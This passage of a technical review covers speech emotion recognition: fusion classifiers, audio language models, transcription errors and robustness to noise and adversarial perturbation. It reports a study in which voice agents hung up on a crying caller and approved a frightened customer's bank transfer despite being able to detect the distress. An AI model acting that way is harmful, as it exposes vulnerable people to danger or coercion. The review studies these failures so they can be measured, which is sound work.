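All of these effects are statistically significant except the one for MELD transcripts, but they are modest. A factor of 1.25 would raise an error rate of 10% to about 12%.

Jing and Laban argue that GPT-audio can't simply be ignoring the voice, because then disagreement between voice and words would hurt its performance no more with the audio than without it. The results for eNTERFACE'05 support this, but they don't show that the model gives the words too much weight, and may even suggest the opposite. The words in this corpus match the labels, so a system that relied on them would usually be right. When the actor's voice suggests a different emotion, a model that uses the voice makes more errors.

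On CMU-MOSEI, the score predicted errors about equally well when the model had only the transcript, so a high score there may mostly identify sentences that are hard to interpret from their words. The results for the other models are less clear. Jing and Laban tested Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice (2024) on samples of MELD and CMU-MOSEI and found no significant effect with audio. On eNTERFACE'05, giving GLM-4-Voice the recordings changed 34–38% of its answers but did not make it more accurate.

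Several of Jing and Laban's own checks weaken the result. GPT-audio gave no usable answer to about 15% of the CMU-MOSEI clips, and counting these as errors removed the effect with audio on that corpus. When they estimated the voice position with a different model and used a simpler analysis, the effect with audio was significant only on CMU-MOSEI.

The model that estimates the voice position also probably relies partly on words to predict valence, so cheerful words in a flat voice could raise the voice's estimated valence and hide some of the conflict. Arousal may cause the score to overstate the conflict. The word position is an average over ordinary words, few of which suggest strong excitement, so a shouted angry sentence can get a high score even though the words and voice agree.

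Jing and Laban also trained conventional classifiers on the six numbers that make up the two positions. These were 85–96% accurate on eNTERFACE'05 and did better on utterances with high conflict scores than on those with low ones. GPT-audio did better on low-conflict utterances. With its more detailed prompt, it was right on 94.4% of them and 85.1% of the high-conflict ones. Jing and Laban suggest that a large gap between words and voice makes the emotions easier for a trained classifier to separate, while the language model has trouble combining the raw evidence.

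Memorising sentences could explain much of the classifiers' success. The three numbers for the words are the same whenever actors speak the same sentence, so a classifier can use them to identify the 30 fixed sentences of eNTERFACE'05 and match each to its label, however strange the voice sounds. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that supervised classifiers handle conflict better. It also doesn't test classifiers that use only sound, since every classifier in it had information about the words.

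### Voice systems from 2026

Some newer models clearly use prosody when a question depends on it. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian speech, includes questions about sentences whose meaning depends on how the speaker says them. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 54.5% of these questions correctly from the audio and only 14.9% from the transcript. But the questions test sentence meaning, so the results don't show that the model can recognise emotion.

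*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) found that every audio language model it tested, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime family, performed at chance when detecting pain in speakers who read neutral sentences. Examples from the same speaker didn't help. Kimi-Audio (2025) scored 50.0% on these sentences but 89.1% when speakers put their pain into words. The gpt-realtime model did react to the sound, but it answered "pain" for 85.0% of the recordings of people who weren't in pain.

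Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou examined whether voice systems act on the emotion in a speaker's voice. They tested four 2026 systems for live spoken conversation: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash. In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, and a synthetic caller cries while insisting that everything is fine. In another, a frightened customer authorises a bank transfer of $8,400. In a third, someone sarcastically agrees to volunteer at a food drive.

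All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs, just as they did when the caller was calm. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time.

Three of the systems could nevertheless detect the emotion. When Bartelds and colleagues played the caller's opening words and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these systems answered yes far more often for the emotional version than for the calm or sincere one. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no mistakes in 20 attempts at each clip. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was unreliable and labelled both the frightened and the calm customer as frightened every time. Five human listeners recognised the emotion in all of the emotional clips.

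This is a different failure from the one in EMIS, where the models answered wrongly even when asked about the tone. These results don't show that the newer systems would do well on EMIS, because a yes-or-no question about one emotion is easier than a choice of four, and the opening words in these clips don't name an emotion that conflicts with the voice. The repeated runs used the same few scripts and voices, so they are much better evidence of how consistently a system treats one caller than of how it would treat others.

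Instructions to consider the caller's tone had mixed effects. Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to approve the transfer based on the words alone if the customer sounded under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live then referred the frightened customer to other staff in all five runs, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus in four each, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash in two. The equivalent instruction for the emergency call made the systems mention the caller's distress more often, but they still hung up in 19 of 20 runs.

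## Classifiers built to weigh tone and words together

Unlike an audio language model, a fusion classifier only has to recognise emotion, and its designers can decide where it combines evidence from tone and words. They rarely specify which should take priority when the two disagree, so the classifier has to learn that from its training recordings.

### Four ways to combine the channels

If a speaker angrily says "Well done, now we're both trapped", an acoustic model might give anger a probability of 80% and happiness 20%, while a text model might give anger 30% and happiness 70%.

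Late fusion combines the finished predictions of an acoustic model and a text model, for example by averaging them. Suppose the only options are anger and happiness, and the acoustic model gives anger 80% while the text model gives happiness 70%. The average for anger is 55%, so the combined prediction matches the tone because the acoustic model is more confident. If the text model had given happiness 90%, the average for anger would be 45% and the prediction would match the words. Adding log-likelihoods is another form of late fusion. Designers can also give one channel a larger weight, but that weight is then the same for every recording.

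Early fusion concatenates the tone and word features and trains one classifier on the result. A linear classifier just adds the evidence from tone to the evidence from words. A network with a hidden layer can also learn combinations, for example that praise in an angry voice usually means anger, but only if the training data contain enough examples of them.

Gated fusion calculates a new weight for each recording. In a simple version,

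$$g = \sigma(W[a;t] + b), \qquad h = g\,a + (1-g)\,t$$

where $a$ and $t$ are vectors for the sound and the text, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. When $g$ is close to 1, the final vector $h$ mostly reflects the sound.

Cross-attention works on a sequence of word vectors and a sequence of sound vectors, which represent different moments of the audio. For each word, it takes a weighted average of the sound vectors, with more weight on those that match the word best. It can also average the word vectors for each moment of sound in the same way. The network could therefore link the word "done" to the stress on it. Cross-attention matches parts of the two channels, but a later layer still has to resolve any conflict between them.

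*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (Li, Bell and Lai, 2024) compares these methods using features from wav2vec 2.0 and the text model RoBERTa. The table gives four-way accuracy on IEMOCAP and the average CCC for valence, arousal and dominance on MSP-Podcast, all with human transcripts.

| Method | IEMOCAP | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63.2% | 0.382 |
| Late fusion | 70.5% | 0.545 |
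| Gated fusion | 71.5% | 0.595 |
| Early fusion | 72.7% | 0.613 |
| Cross-attention | 73.0% | 0.611 |

Simply joining the features worked about as well as cross-attention. A more elaborate method, tensor fusion, reached 74.2% on IEMOCAP but only 0.498 on MSP-Podcast, so a good result on one corpus is weak evidence that a fusion method is better in general.

### Why one channel can end up underused

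When a network learns from both channels at once, the easier one can stop the other from learning. Suppose the network adds a text score and an audio score for each emotion and converts the totals to probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct emotion's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct emotion. Both encoders receive this same error signal. With two emotions and no training, $p$ is about 0.5 and the signal has a size of 0.5. Once the words alone raise $p$ to 0.95, the signal shrinks to 0.05. The audio encoder then learns ten times more slowly, even if the tone would have been good evidence.

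Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) make this argument more generally in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*. When they trained a network on CMU-MOSI, a set of opinion videos, the loss for text fell quickly while the losses for sound and video stayed nearly flat.

The problem is not specific to speech. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that the best single-channel network often beat the joint one at classifying videos. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, suggested that networks rely on whichever channel they learn from fastest. They measured this with a conditional utilisation rate, the share of accuracy that depends on having a second channel:

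$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(m_0, m_1) - A(m_0)}{A(m_0, m_1)}$$

Here $A(m_0, m_1)$ is the accuracy of the network's branch for channel $m_0$ when it can also use $m_1$, and $A(m_0)$ is its accuracy when it can't. In a network for recognising hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for depth images given colour images but only 0.01 for colour given depth, which means the network had almost stopped using colour. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that a simplified late-fusion network will learn to use only some of its channels.

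A network may also neglect a channel because it contains little information. Adding sound to text and video raised accuracy on CMU-MOSI from 74.4% to only 74.9%, but Li and colleagues note that the speakers' voices don't convey much emotion. Underuse is clearer on CREMA-D, where *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) found that a network trained jointly on voices and faces made too little use of the faces, although they were the better guide to the emotion.

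Whether emotion is easier to recognize from sound or from text depends on the corpus. *Heterogeneous bimodal attention fusion for speech emotion recognition* (2025) reports that text beat sound by 24 to 31 points on MELD, while *AmbER²* (2026) found sound better than text on most measures on IEMOCAP. On fixed-sentence corpora such as RAVDESS, sound is always easier.

One remedy is to give each channel its own loss, as *Bimodal Connection Attention Fusion for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) does, so that the audio encoder keeps receiving a training signal even when the text encoder already predicts the emotion correctly. Another is to control the order of the training examples, which *Leveraging Self-Paced Curriculum Learning for Enhanced Modality Balance* (2026) used to reduce the contribution of text in one model from three times that of the weakest channel to twice.

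Balancing a classifier's inputs does not necessarily make it more accurate. Kaffeza and colleagues tested four published balancing methods, and none reliably beat joining the features. Training each encoder separately before combining them was more dependable, but it raised accuracy on CMU-MOSI by less than a point. They didn't test utterances whose tone and words conflict, where neglecting the voice should reduce accuracy most.

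### How FAS works

Huang and colleagues designed a classifier specifically for conflict utterances and called it FAS, for Fusion Acoustic-Semantic. (Peng and colleagues later renamed it DAS.) It predicts one of seven emotions in five steps:

1. Two frozen encoders process the recording. Whisper supplies what Huang and colleagues call the semantic features, with 1,280 numbers per time step. MingTok-Audio supplies the acoustic features, with 64 numbers per step. MingTok-Audio is an audio tokeniser, a network that compresses speech into a compact form from which another network can regenerate the sound.
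2. FAS averages every five neighbouring vectors to shorten both sequences.
3. It calculates the length of each remaining vector, $\lVert f \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2}$, and keeps the 16 longest from Whisper and the 8 longest from MingTok-Audio. A learned layer converts vectors from both encoders to a common size of 512 numbers.
4. Two learned vectors, called queries, each take a weighted average of the 24 vectors. The weights depend on how well each vector matches the query.
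5. A small network converts the result into probabilities for the seven emotions.

Huang and colleagues choose the longest vectors because they expect emotional moments to produce stronger activity in the network, but a vector's length need not correspond to loudness or emotion. Huang and colleagues also say that FAS detects discrepancies and applies a "confidence-aware decision rule", but none of the five steps compares an emotion suggested by the words with one suggested by the tone. Any such rule would have to be implicit in the learned weights.

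The training data came from six corpora, including IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and ESD. About 26 of the 59 hours came from RAVDESS and ESD, in which speakers repeat the same sentences in different emotions, so training on them encourages the classifier to use tone.

### Results on CASE

The "Well done" sentence comes from the test set, called CASE. The set contains 378 synthetic clips (230 in Chinese and 148 in English) in 21 voices, totaling about 19 minutes. Twelve experts vetted the clips and rejected any whose tone was weak or ambiguous. The correct answer for each clip is the emotion expressed by its tone.

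The table compares accuracy on CASE with accuracy on ESD and RAVDESS. For the single encoders, the researchers averaged the vectors over the recording and trained a small classifier on the average, using the same corpora as for FAS. They prompted Qwen2.5-Omni without training it further.

| System | CASE | ESD | RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | 59.38% | 87.27% | 76.61% |
| Same two encoders, features joined | 53.65% | Not reported | 75.40% |
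| Whisper | 47.26% | 84.53% | 62.30% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.66% | 51.60% | 75.35% |
| HuBERT | 32.90% | 80.10% | 69.96% |
| Three audio tokenisers, each alone | 24.54–30.03% | 28.73–37.61% | 22.78–37.90% |

Always answering "sad", the commonest label, would score 21.7% on CASE.

Huang and colleagues blame the low scores on how the encoders represent speech. In their view, Whisper is biased towards the meaning of the words, HuBERT mixes words and tone inseparably, and audio language models inherit Whisper's bias. Whisper's results don't fit this explanation well. The correct label on CASE always differs from the emotion assigned to the words, so an encoder that mostly captured the words' meaning should do badly, but Whisper did better than any other single encoder. It also scored 84.53% on ESD, where the words give no clue to the emotion.

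Other studies have found information about tone in Whisper. In *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), a simple classifier using Whisper's averaged output recognised emotion with 57.6% accuracy, compared with 23.7% for always choosing the most common emotion. In Koduru and colleagues' speaking-style tests, accuracy rose from about 51% in Whisper's first layer to about 83% in its last. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) found that adding separate prosody measurements hardly helped a classifier that already used Whisper's learned layers.

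*WHISTRESS* (2025) found less information about pitch, energy and duration in Whisper's deeper layers, which is partial evidence that those layers keep less of the speaker's tone. But a classifier can recognise an angry voice without being able to recover its exact pitch.

The results also don't establish that the words misled the weaker systems. Huang and colleagues labelled the emotion of the words in every clip but didn't report how often the systems' answers matched those labels, so HuBERT may have misread the synthetic voices instead. They didn't test a classifier on the transcripts alone either, and some sentences give away the tone. The words "Don't worry about the dishes, I'll just do them. Again." are labelled "neutral", but a good reader would probably guess that the speaker is angry.

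Peng and colleagues take the tokenisers' low scores as a sign that acoustic evidence alone isn't enough. But the tokenisers also did badly on ESD and RAVDESS, where tone is the only evidence. A more likely explanation is that a small classifier can't extract much information about emotion from an average of their output.

### How much the design of FAS adds

With 378 clips, the standard error is about 2.5 points for an accuracy near 59% and roughly 3.6 points for the difference between two such scores. FAS's 12-point lead over Whisper is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its 5.7-point lead over joining the features could be.

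That smaller lead is probably also too high, because the researchers tried six combinations of how many vectors to keep and chose the one that scored best on CASE itself. The six scores ranged from 55.2% to 59.4% and averaged 57.1%, only 3.4 points above joining the features. They also used a single random seed, so it's unclear how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. Keeping vectors at random instead of by length gave 55.5% on CASE and slightly better results than FAS on MELD.

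The published percentages also don't quite match the size of the test set. No whole number of clips out of 378 gives 59.38%, but 228 out of 384 does, and Whisper's 47.26% corresponds to 181 out of 383. A few extra or repeated clips could shift a score by a point or two, enough to affect comparisons between versions of FAS but not to erase its lead over Whisper.

Joining the features provides more than half of that lead. It isn't clear how much the second encoder contributes to the rest, because the researchers never tried selecting vectors and using learned queries with Whisper alone. When they replaced MingTok-Audio with two other tokenisers, FAS still scored about 58%. When they replaced Whisper with CLAP, an audio-text encoder, FAS scored 33.9%, slightly below CLAP alone. Using separate encoders is evidently not enough, and most of the useful information seems to come from Whisper.

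Neither FAS nor the classifiers compared with it identified any of the 61 fearful or disgusted clips. Peng and colleagues partly blame the small number of such clips in the test set, but none of the systems were trained on that set, so a shortage of these emotions in the training data is a better explanation.

FAS was no better than Whisper overall on ordinary speech from corpora it hadn't been trained on. It scored 51.1% on Emo-Emilia, 40.0% on the Italian corpus EMOVO and 68.1% on EmoDB, compared with Whisper's 50.5%, 43.1% and 68.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni did much better on Emo-Emilia (70.6%) and EmoDB (87.9%). Using FAS in a general-purpose system would therefore mean giving up some accuracy on ordinary speech to do better when tone and words conflict.

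### Describing the voice in words

VowelPrompt converts the tone into text for a language model. An alignment program first matches the transcript to the recording to find where each vowel starts and ends. VowelPrompt then measures each vowel's average pitch, pitch slope, pitch variation, average loudness, loudness variation, and duration. It adjusts these values for the speaker and the type of vowel, since some vowels are naturally longer or louder than others. It then sorts each value into one of five levels and writes a description, for example that the vowel in "babe" has very low pitch and high duration.

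Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, which they didn't train, and with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which also received the preceding conversation. They compared the method with SpeechCueLLM, which describes the prosody of the whole sentence. The table gives weighted F1 scores.

| Model and corpus | Transcript only | With sentence descriptions | With vowel descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
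| GPT-4o, IEMOCAP | 41.0 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o, MELD | 60.9 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, IEMOCAP | 70.3 | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MELD | 67.4 | 67.1 | 69.6 |

The vowel descriptions helped in every case, but much less on MELD, where the words already predict the labels well. Sentence descriptions made GPT-4o clearly worse on MELD, so adding accurate information about the voice doesn't always improve predictions.

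Written descriptions may have little advantage over ordinary audio vectors. When Wang and colleagues fed Whisper's output into the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B instead, the model scored 72.7 on IEMOCAP and 68.9 on MELD, less than a point below VowelPrompt. The descriptions are easier for a person to inspect, but they leave out voice quality and any laugh that falls between words.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled the words of each MELD transcript and found that F1 fell only from 68.9 to 67.0. They interpret this as a sign that the model relies heavily on prosody. But shuffling keeps every emotional word in the transcript, and a model can often guess the emotion from the words alone, whatever their order.

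GPT-4o scored 64.9 on EmoDB from transcripts alone, which suggests a problem with the tests. EmoDB uses fixed sentences, so a transcript should give almost no information about the emotion label. Until someone explains this score, VowelPrompt's 69.9 on the same corpus is hard to interpret.

How VowelPrompt weighs conflicting words and tone is also uncertain. Words and prosody had similar influence in a swap test on happy and sad sentences, but Wang and colleagues didn't test VowelPrompt on sentences recorded with conflicting words and tone, such as those in CASE or EMIS.

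### When the transcript is wrong

VowelPrompt needs a transcript to get the words and locate the vowels. Shifting the boundaries of 15% of the vowels lowered its F1 on MELD by only half a point, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it with misrecognised words.

The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words the speaker actually said. If a recogniser turns "trapped" into "tracked" in "Well done, now we're both trapped", the rate is one in six, or 17%. Turning "now" into "how" gives the same rate but does less damage to the emotional evidence.

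Early studies disagreed about how much speech recognition errors harm emotion recognition. On the recordings of children with a robot dog, an error rate above 30% lowered emotion accuracy by less than three points, while *ASR and Emotional Speech* (2023) found a drop of almost ten points at a similar rate on IEMOCAP. Amiriparian and colleagues revisited the question for deep learning systems in 2021.

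Li and colleagues compared transcripts from eleven speech recognisers. On IEMOCAP, a transcript error rate of 12% made almost no difference to accuracy. At 40%, the text classifier's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 52.8%, but the fusion systems lost only 3.6 to 4.5 points because they could still use the sound. Cross-attention had the largest loss of the six fusion methods, 4.5 points based on the paper's reported accuracies, although Li and colleagues describe it as relatively robust, with a maximum loss of 3.5 points.

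Transcription errors mostly harmed valence prediction. On MSP-Podcast, a text model's CCC for valence fell from 0.524 with human transcripts to 0.465 at a word error rate of 40%, while its already low score for arousal hardly changed. This makes it harder to tell anger from happiness, which differ mainly in valence. *Fusing ASR Outputs in Joint Training for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) found that, among the emotions it compared on IEMOCAP, happy speech had the highest word error rate and angry speech the lowest. Short utterances also had more errors, perhaps because they gave the recogniser less context.

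Error rates were much higher on MELD, at 30–65%, which helps explain why Combei's lexical system did so much better with MELD's own transcripts than with Whisper's.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair the transcripts. A language model merged the eleven versions of each sentence, and a second model corrected the result. This lowered the transcripts' error rate on IEMOCAP from 12.3% to 10.1%. With a new fusion method as well, emotion recognition accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.7%. Better transcripts probably explain little of that gain, since even human transcripts had given at most 74.3% with the older fusion methods.

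## What reliance on tone means for robustness

Transcript errors mostly damage the evidence from words. More kinds of interference can affect tone, because anything that changes the sound of a recording can change the prediction, even if it has nothing to do with emotion.

### Silence, coughs and noise

When participants in the Aalborg study hesitated before speaking, the system placed its point in the sad quadrant. Borre and colleagues don't explain why. Sad speech tends to be quiet and full of pauses, so silence may resemble it more than other emotional speech, and the model has no category for silence. A customer who waits quietly while an agent looks up an account could therefore be labeled sad. A speech detector in front of the classifier would prevent most of these errors.

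Coughs have a different effect. Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, wrote 2,029 tests and ran them on eleven models trained on MSP-Podcast, including those that Wagner and colleagues had compared. For some of the tests, they added noise at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

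where $P$ is the power of each sound. They added a single cough or sneeze at 10 decibels (dB), which gives the speech ten times the power of the noise, and white noise (a steady hiss) at 20 dB, which gives it a hundred times the power. The table shows how often a large HuBERT model changed its answer to "happy".

| Answer for the clean clip | With a cough | With a sneeze | With white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
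| Angry | 24% | 22% | 6% |
| Neutral | 37% | 34% | 0% |
| Sad | 36% | 32% | 0% |

Adding one cough changed the prediction to "happy" for about a third of these clips. Derington and colleagues suggest that the models may confuse coughs and sneezes with laughter, which also consists of bursts of breath. The white noise mostly pushed angry and happy clips towards "neutral" and "sad", so the shift towards "happy" seems to come from the kind of sound and not from noise in general. However, the white noise was weaker, so it isn't an exact control.

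### Changes in the recording

A gain of $g$ dB multiplies every sample of a recording by $10^{g/20}$, so 6 dB roughly doubles the amplitude. In an open space, doubling the distance to the microphone lowers the level of the voice by about 6 dB. A classifier that uses raw energy could therefore mistake a speaker who steps back for one who has calmed down. Some systems rescale each recording to a standard level. This removes the effect of gain but not the full effect of distance, because echoes and background noise are stronger relative to a distant voice.

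In *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), researchers re-recorded IEMOCAP through the microphones of iCub, a humanoid robot. A network trained with added noise correctly classified 54.5% of the original clips and 40.0% of the re-recorded ones. A speaker's loudness can also cause errors. In *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), a benchmark of distant and shouted speech, shouting greatly lowered the F1 score for an emotion that normally has low arousal.

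Muffled speech produces the reverse error. In *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Surgical and Fabric Masks*, Yang, Nayan and colleagues played CREMA-D clips through a small loudspeaker covered by a mask and trained support vector machines on the new recordings. Average recall was 59% on the original clips, 47% with a surgical mask and 46% with a fabric one. Recall for happiness fell from 57% to 30%, while recall for sadness rose from 54% to 57–59%. They attribute the rise to reduced loudness, which made the classifier more likely to label clips "sad". The original clips were not played through the loudspeaker, so the loudspeaker and the recorder may have caused some of the loss in recall.

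Telephone lines remove high frequencies and compress differences in loudness. Derington and colleagues simulated a poor phone connection and also compared simultaneous recordings from a headset, a phone and a boundary microphone. The best model, a large wav2vec 2.0 whose pre-training included telephone speech, passed 69% of all their robustness tests, while the convolutional network without pre-training passed 31%. These percentages depend on pass marks that the researchers chose as examples, but the ranking is informative. The researchers conclude that most of the models are not robust enough for applications with background noise or different microphones.

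### Differences between speakers

A classifier can also learn how particular people sound when they are angry and then fail on speakers it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained seven published designs twice, once with the same speakers in the training and test data and once with different speakers in each.

| Model and corpus | Same speakers | New speakers |
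|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, EmoDB | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, RAVDESS | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| EmoFormer, RAVDESS | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| EmoFormer, EARS (107 speakers) | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Convolutional network, SAVEE (4 speakers) | 88.1% | 25.0% |

Across 21 combinations of model and corpus, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 points when models were tested on unfamiliar voices. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute this to models memorising speakers, but the largest drops have other causes too. For several models, the easier test included altered copies of training clips, because the original studies made the copies before splitting the data. On SAVEE, the stricter test also left very few speakers to learn from. The wav2vec 2.0 model used no altered copies, so its losses of 7 to 26 points better indicate how much unfamiliar voices reduce accuracy.

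Some groups are scarce in the training data. Borre and colleagues cite a survey in which only five of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. Speech disorders could also cause systematic errors. Parkinson's disease, for example, often makes speech quieter and flatter, and a classifier that relies on tone might mislabel that speech as sad.

Derington and colleagues compared models' predictions by sex, accent, language and the speaker's usual pitch, but not by age or speech disorder. Every model passed at least 88% of these fairness tests on each task, though most had slight language biases. The researchers set the pass marks by simulating models that answer at random, since random answers favour no group. A model can therefore pass without being accurate for anyone, and they warn that passing does not prove a model is fair.

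### Speakers who perform an emotion

An actor can change a classifier's output without changing a word, as the actors in RAVDESS do. Ordinary people also do this to some extent. Almost all the teenagers in the Aalborg study said they alter their pitch around friends, and some adults described sounding cheerful to comfort somebody or using their voice to pressure people at work.

Most of the speakers couldn't control the system reliably, as their errors on the anger target showed. But a speaker needs less skill when a rough impression of arousal is enough. If a call centre answers angry callers first, people have a reason to shout. A classifier that labels the shouting "angry" describes the voice correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat the label as evidence that the caller is angrier than someone who stays polite. A system that read only the transcript would have a similar weakness,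 since callers can also choose angry words.

### Synthetic voices

A speech synthesiser can say any sentence in a chosen tone, but a classifier may not recognise that tone even when people do. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, trained emotion2vec on human recordings and tested it on synthetic versions of the same texts. Annotators had removed any clip that didn't clearly express the intended emotion. Accuracy fell from 71.3% to 49.6% on IEMOCAP and from 99.6% to 15.3% on TESS, an acted corpus that repeats the same texts in every emotion. When they trained the model on synthetic speech instead, it scored 91.8% on synthetic TESS and 15.0% on the human recordings.

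The encoder apparently represents whether a voice is synthetic or human more clearly than it represents the voice's emotion. A simple classifier using its output could tell synthetic from human speech 99.8% of the time, but identified the emotion only 59.9% of the time. Ge and colleagues trace most of the mismatch to the step in which a synthesiser predicts compressed speech codes.

They also conclude that more advanced recognisers have the same problem, but their figures don't support this well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on synthetic speech than on human speech for both corpora (72.0% against 65.1% on IEMOCAP, and 26.5% against 22.1% on TESS). Another recogniser, C2SER, scored four points lower on synthetic speech for IEMOCAP and seven points higher for TESS. The collapse may be specific to emotion2vec and similar classifiers.

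This makes low voice-label scores on the conflict benchmarks harder to interpret, since most of them use synthetic voices. It also makes voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words, an unreliable way to deceive a classifier. A voice converted to sound angry might convince a listener but get a different label from the classifier.

### Small changes that listeners barely notice

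An attacker who can examine a classifier can calculate a small change to its input that alters its output. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, tested this on networks trained on German, Italian and English acted speech. The attacks that used full knowledge of the network reduced average accuracy to 6–7% in each language. Some attacks that used only the network's outputs also worked well, though less consistently. These attacks altered the spectrogram, the picture of the sound that the network takes as input, which is easier than altering a recording.

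In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) altered the sound wave itself and tested four-way emotion recognition on IEMOCAP. They limited the disturbance to a thousandth of the speech's power (30 dB below it).

| Model | Clean recordings | Under attack | Under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
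| wav2vec 2.0 | 67.5% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| HuBERT | 68.9% | 0.9% | 32.7% |
| WavLM | 71.2% | 1.3% | 34.0% |

Accuracy can fall far below the 25% chance level because the attacker is looking for a wrong answer. The defence follows from a simple condition. A classifier of this kind converts a recording $x$ into a point $z(x)$ and chooses an emotion according to the region that contains the point. A disturbance $\delta$ can't change the answer if

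$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x) \rVert < m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is the distance from the point to the nearest boundary. Mousavi and colleagues trained the encoders to move the point less and then trained the classifiers to leave wider margins. This cost about three points of accuracy on clean recordings. Retraining the whole wav2vec 2.0 model against attacks on the emotion task raised its score under attack to 38.7%, with 62.6% on clean recordings.

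These are worst cases, because the attacker knew everything about the model, made several attempts on each clip, and edited the file directly instead of playing a sound in a room. The attack also lowered wav2vec 2.0's accuracy at recognising spoken commands from 95.2% to 5.5%, so the weakness isn't a consequence of relying on tone, and a system that follows the words could be just as vulnerable.

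### Laughter in speaker verification

Laughter also disrupts systems that don't try to recognize emotion, such as speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The usual measure for speaker verification is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person.

*Improved I-vector-based Speaker Recognition for Utterances with Speaker Generated Non-speech sounds* reports a test with 30 speakers from a corpus of conversations. The columns show what the system had for each speaker in advance.

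| Test recording | Ordinary speech only | Speech and laughter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Speech-laughs | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Laughter | 27.6% | 13.9% |

Errors were five times as common with speech-laughs, in which the speaker laughs while saying words. All the recordings lasted between 2.5 and 3 seconds, so differences in length can't explain the result. Using examples of each person's laughter reduced the errors and hardly affected results on ordinary speech.

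A newer type of network has the same problem. *Laugh Betrays You?* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2022) reports an equal error rate of 0.8% for ordinary speech, 18–19% when comparing speech with laughter, and 23–24% when comparing two laughs. The laughter clips averaged only 1.4 seconds, which probably explains part of the increase. Training on speech with laughs attached lowered the two laughter error rates to 14–15% and 18–20%, but raised the rate for ordinary speech to 1.7%.

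A laugh doesn't change who is speaking, so these are all clearly errors. But in emotion recognition, a laugh can be good evidence of happiness, so training a classifier to ignore laughter would remove some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

### What systems led by words miss

A classifier that relies on tone may label a caller "calm" when she says in a flat voice that she can't go on. One that relies on words would probably detect her distress, but might miss it in another caller who says through tears that everything is fine.

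Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio averaged 73.3% on two datasets where the transcript usually reveals the emotion, but only 19.6% on TESS and CREMA-D, where it doesn't. Prompting the models to attend to the voice made no difference.

Relying on words seems to offer some protection against noise. In tests by Derington and colleagues, the four models whose valence predictions responded most to words also passed the most robustness tests for valence. Across all eleven models, the correlation between responsiveness to words and robustness is about 0.7. One explanation is that a poor phone line spoils the finer details of tone but leaves words recognisable. But better pre-training could also explain the correlation by improving both abilities separately, and a smaller HuBERT model responded strongly to words without being robust.

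The protection ends when the words become hard to recognise. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) therefore tests transcription on emotional speech, a range of English accents, background music and noise, and conversations where people talk over one another. Testing emotional speech is important because a speech recogniser that fails on shouting or crying would lose the words when they matter most.

### A test plan for developers

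A developer could run the following tests before using a system. The last column compares them with the most extensive published suite described here.

| Test | Desired result | In the suite by Derington and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Have a neutral synthetic voice read the transcripts | The words influence the prediction only as much as the application requires | Yes, in eight languages |
| Record the same words in conflicting tones | Answers match listeners' judgements, or the chosen channel | No |
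| Raise and lower the volume by up to 12 dB | The prediction stays the same | Only changes of 1–2 dB |
| Raise and lower the pitch in small steps | The prediction changes only when listeners' ratings do | No, but it compares speakers with low, medium and high voices |
| Insert happy, nervous and mocking laughs | The prediction follows listeners' new ratings | No, but it inserts coughs and sneezes |
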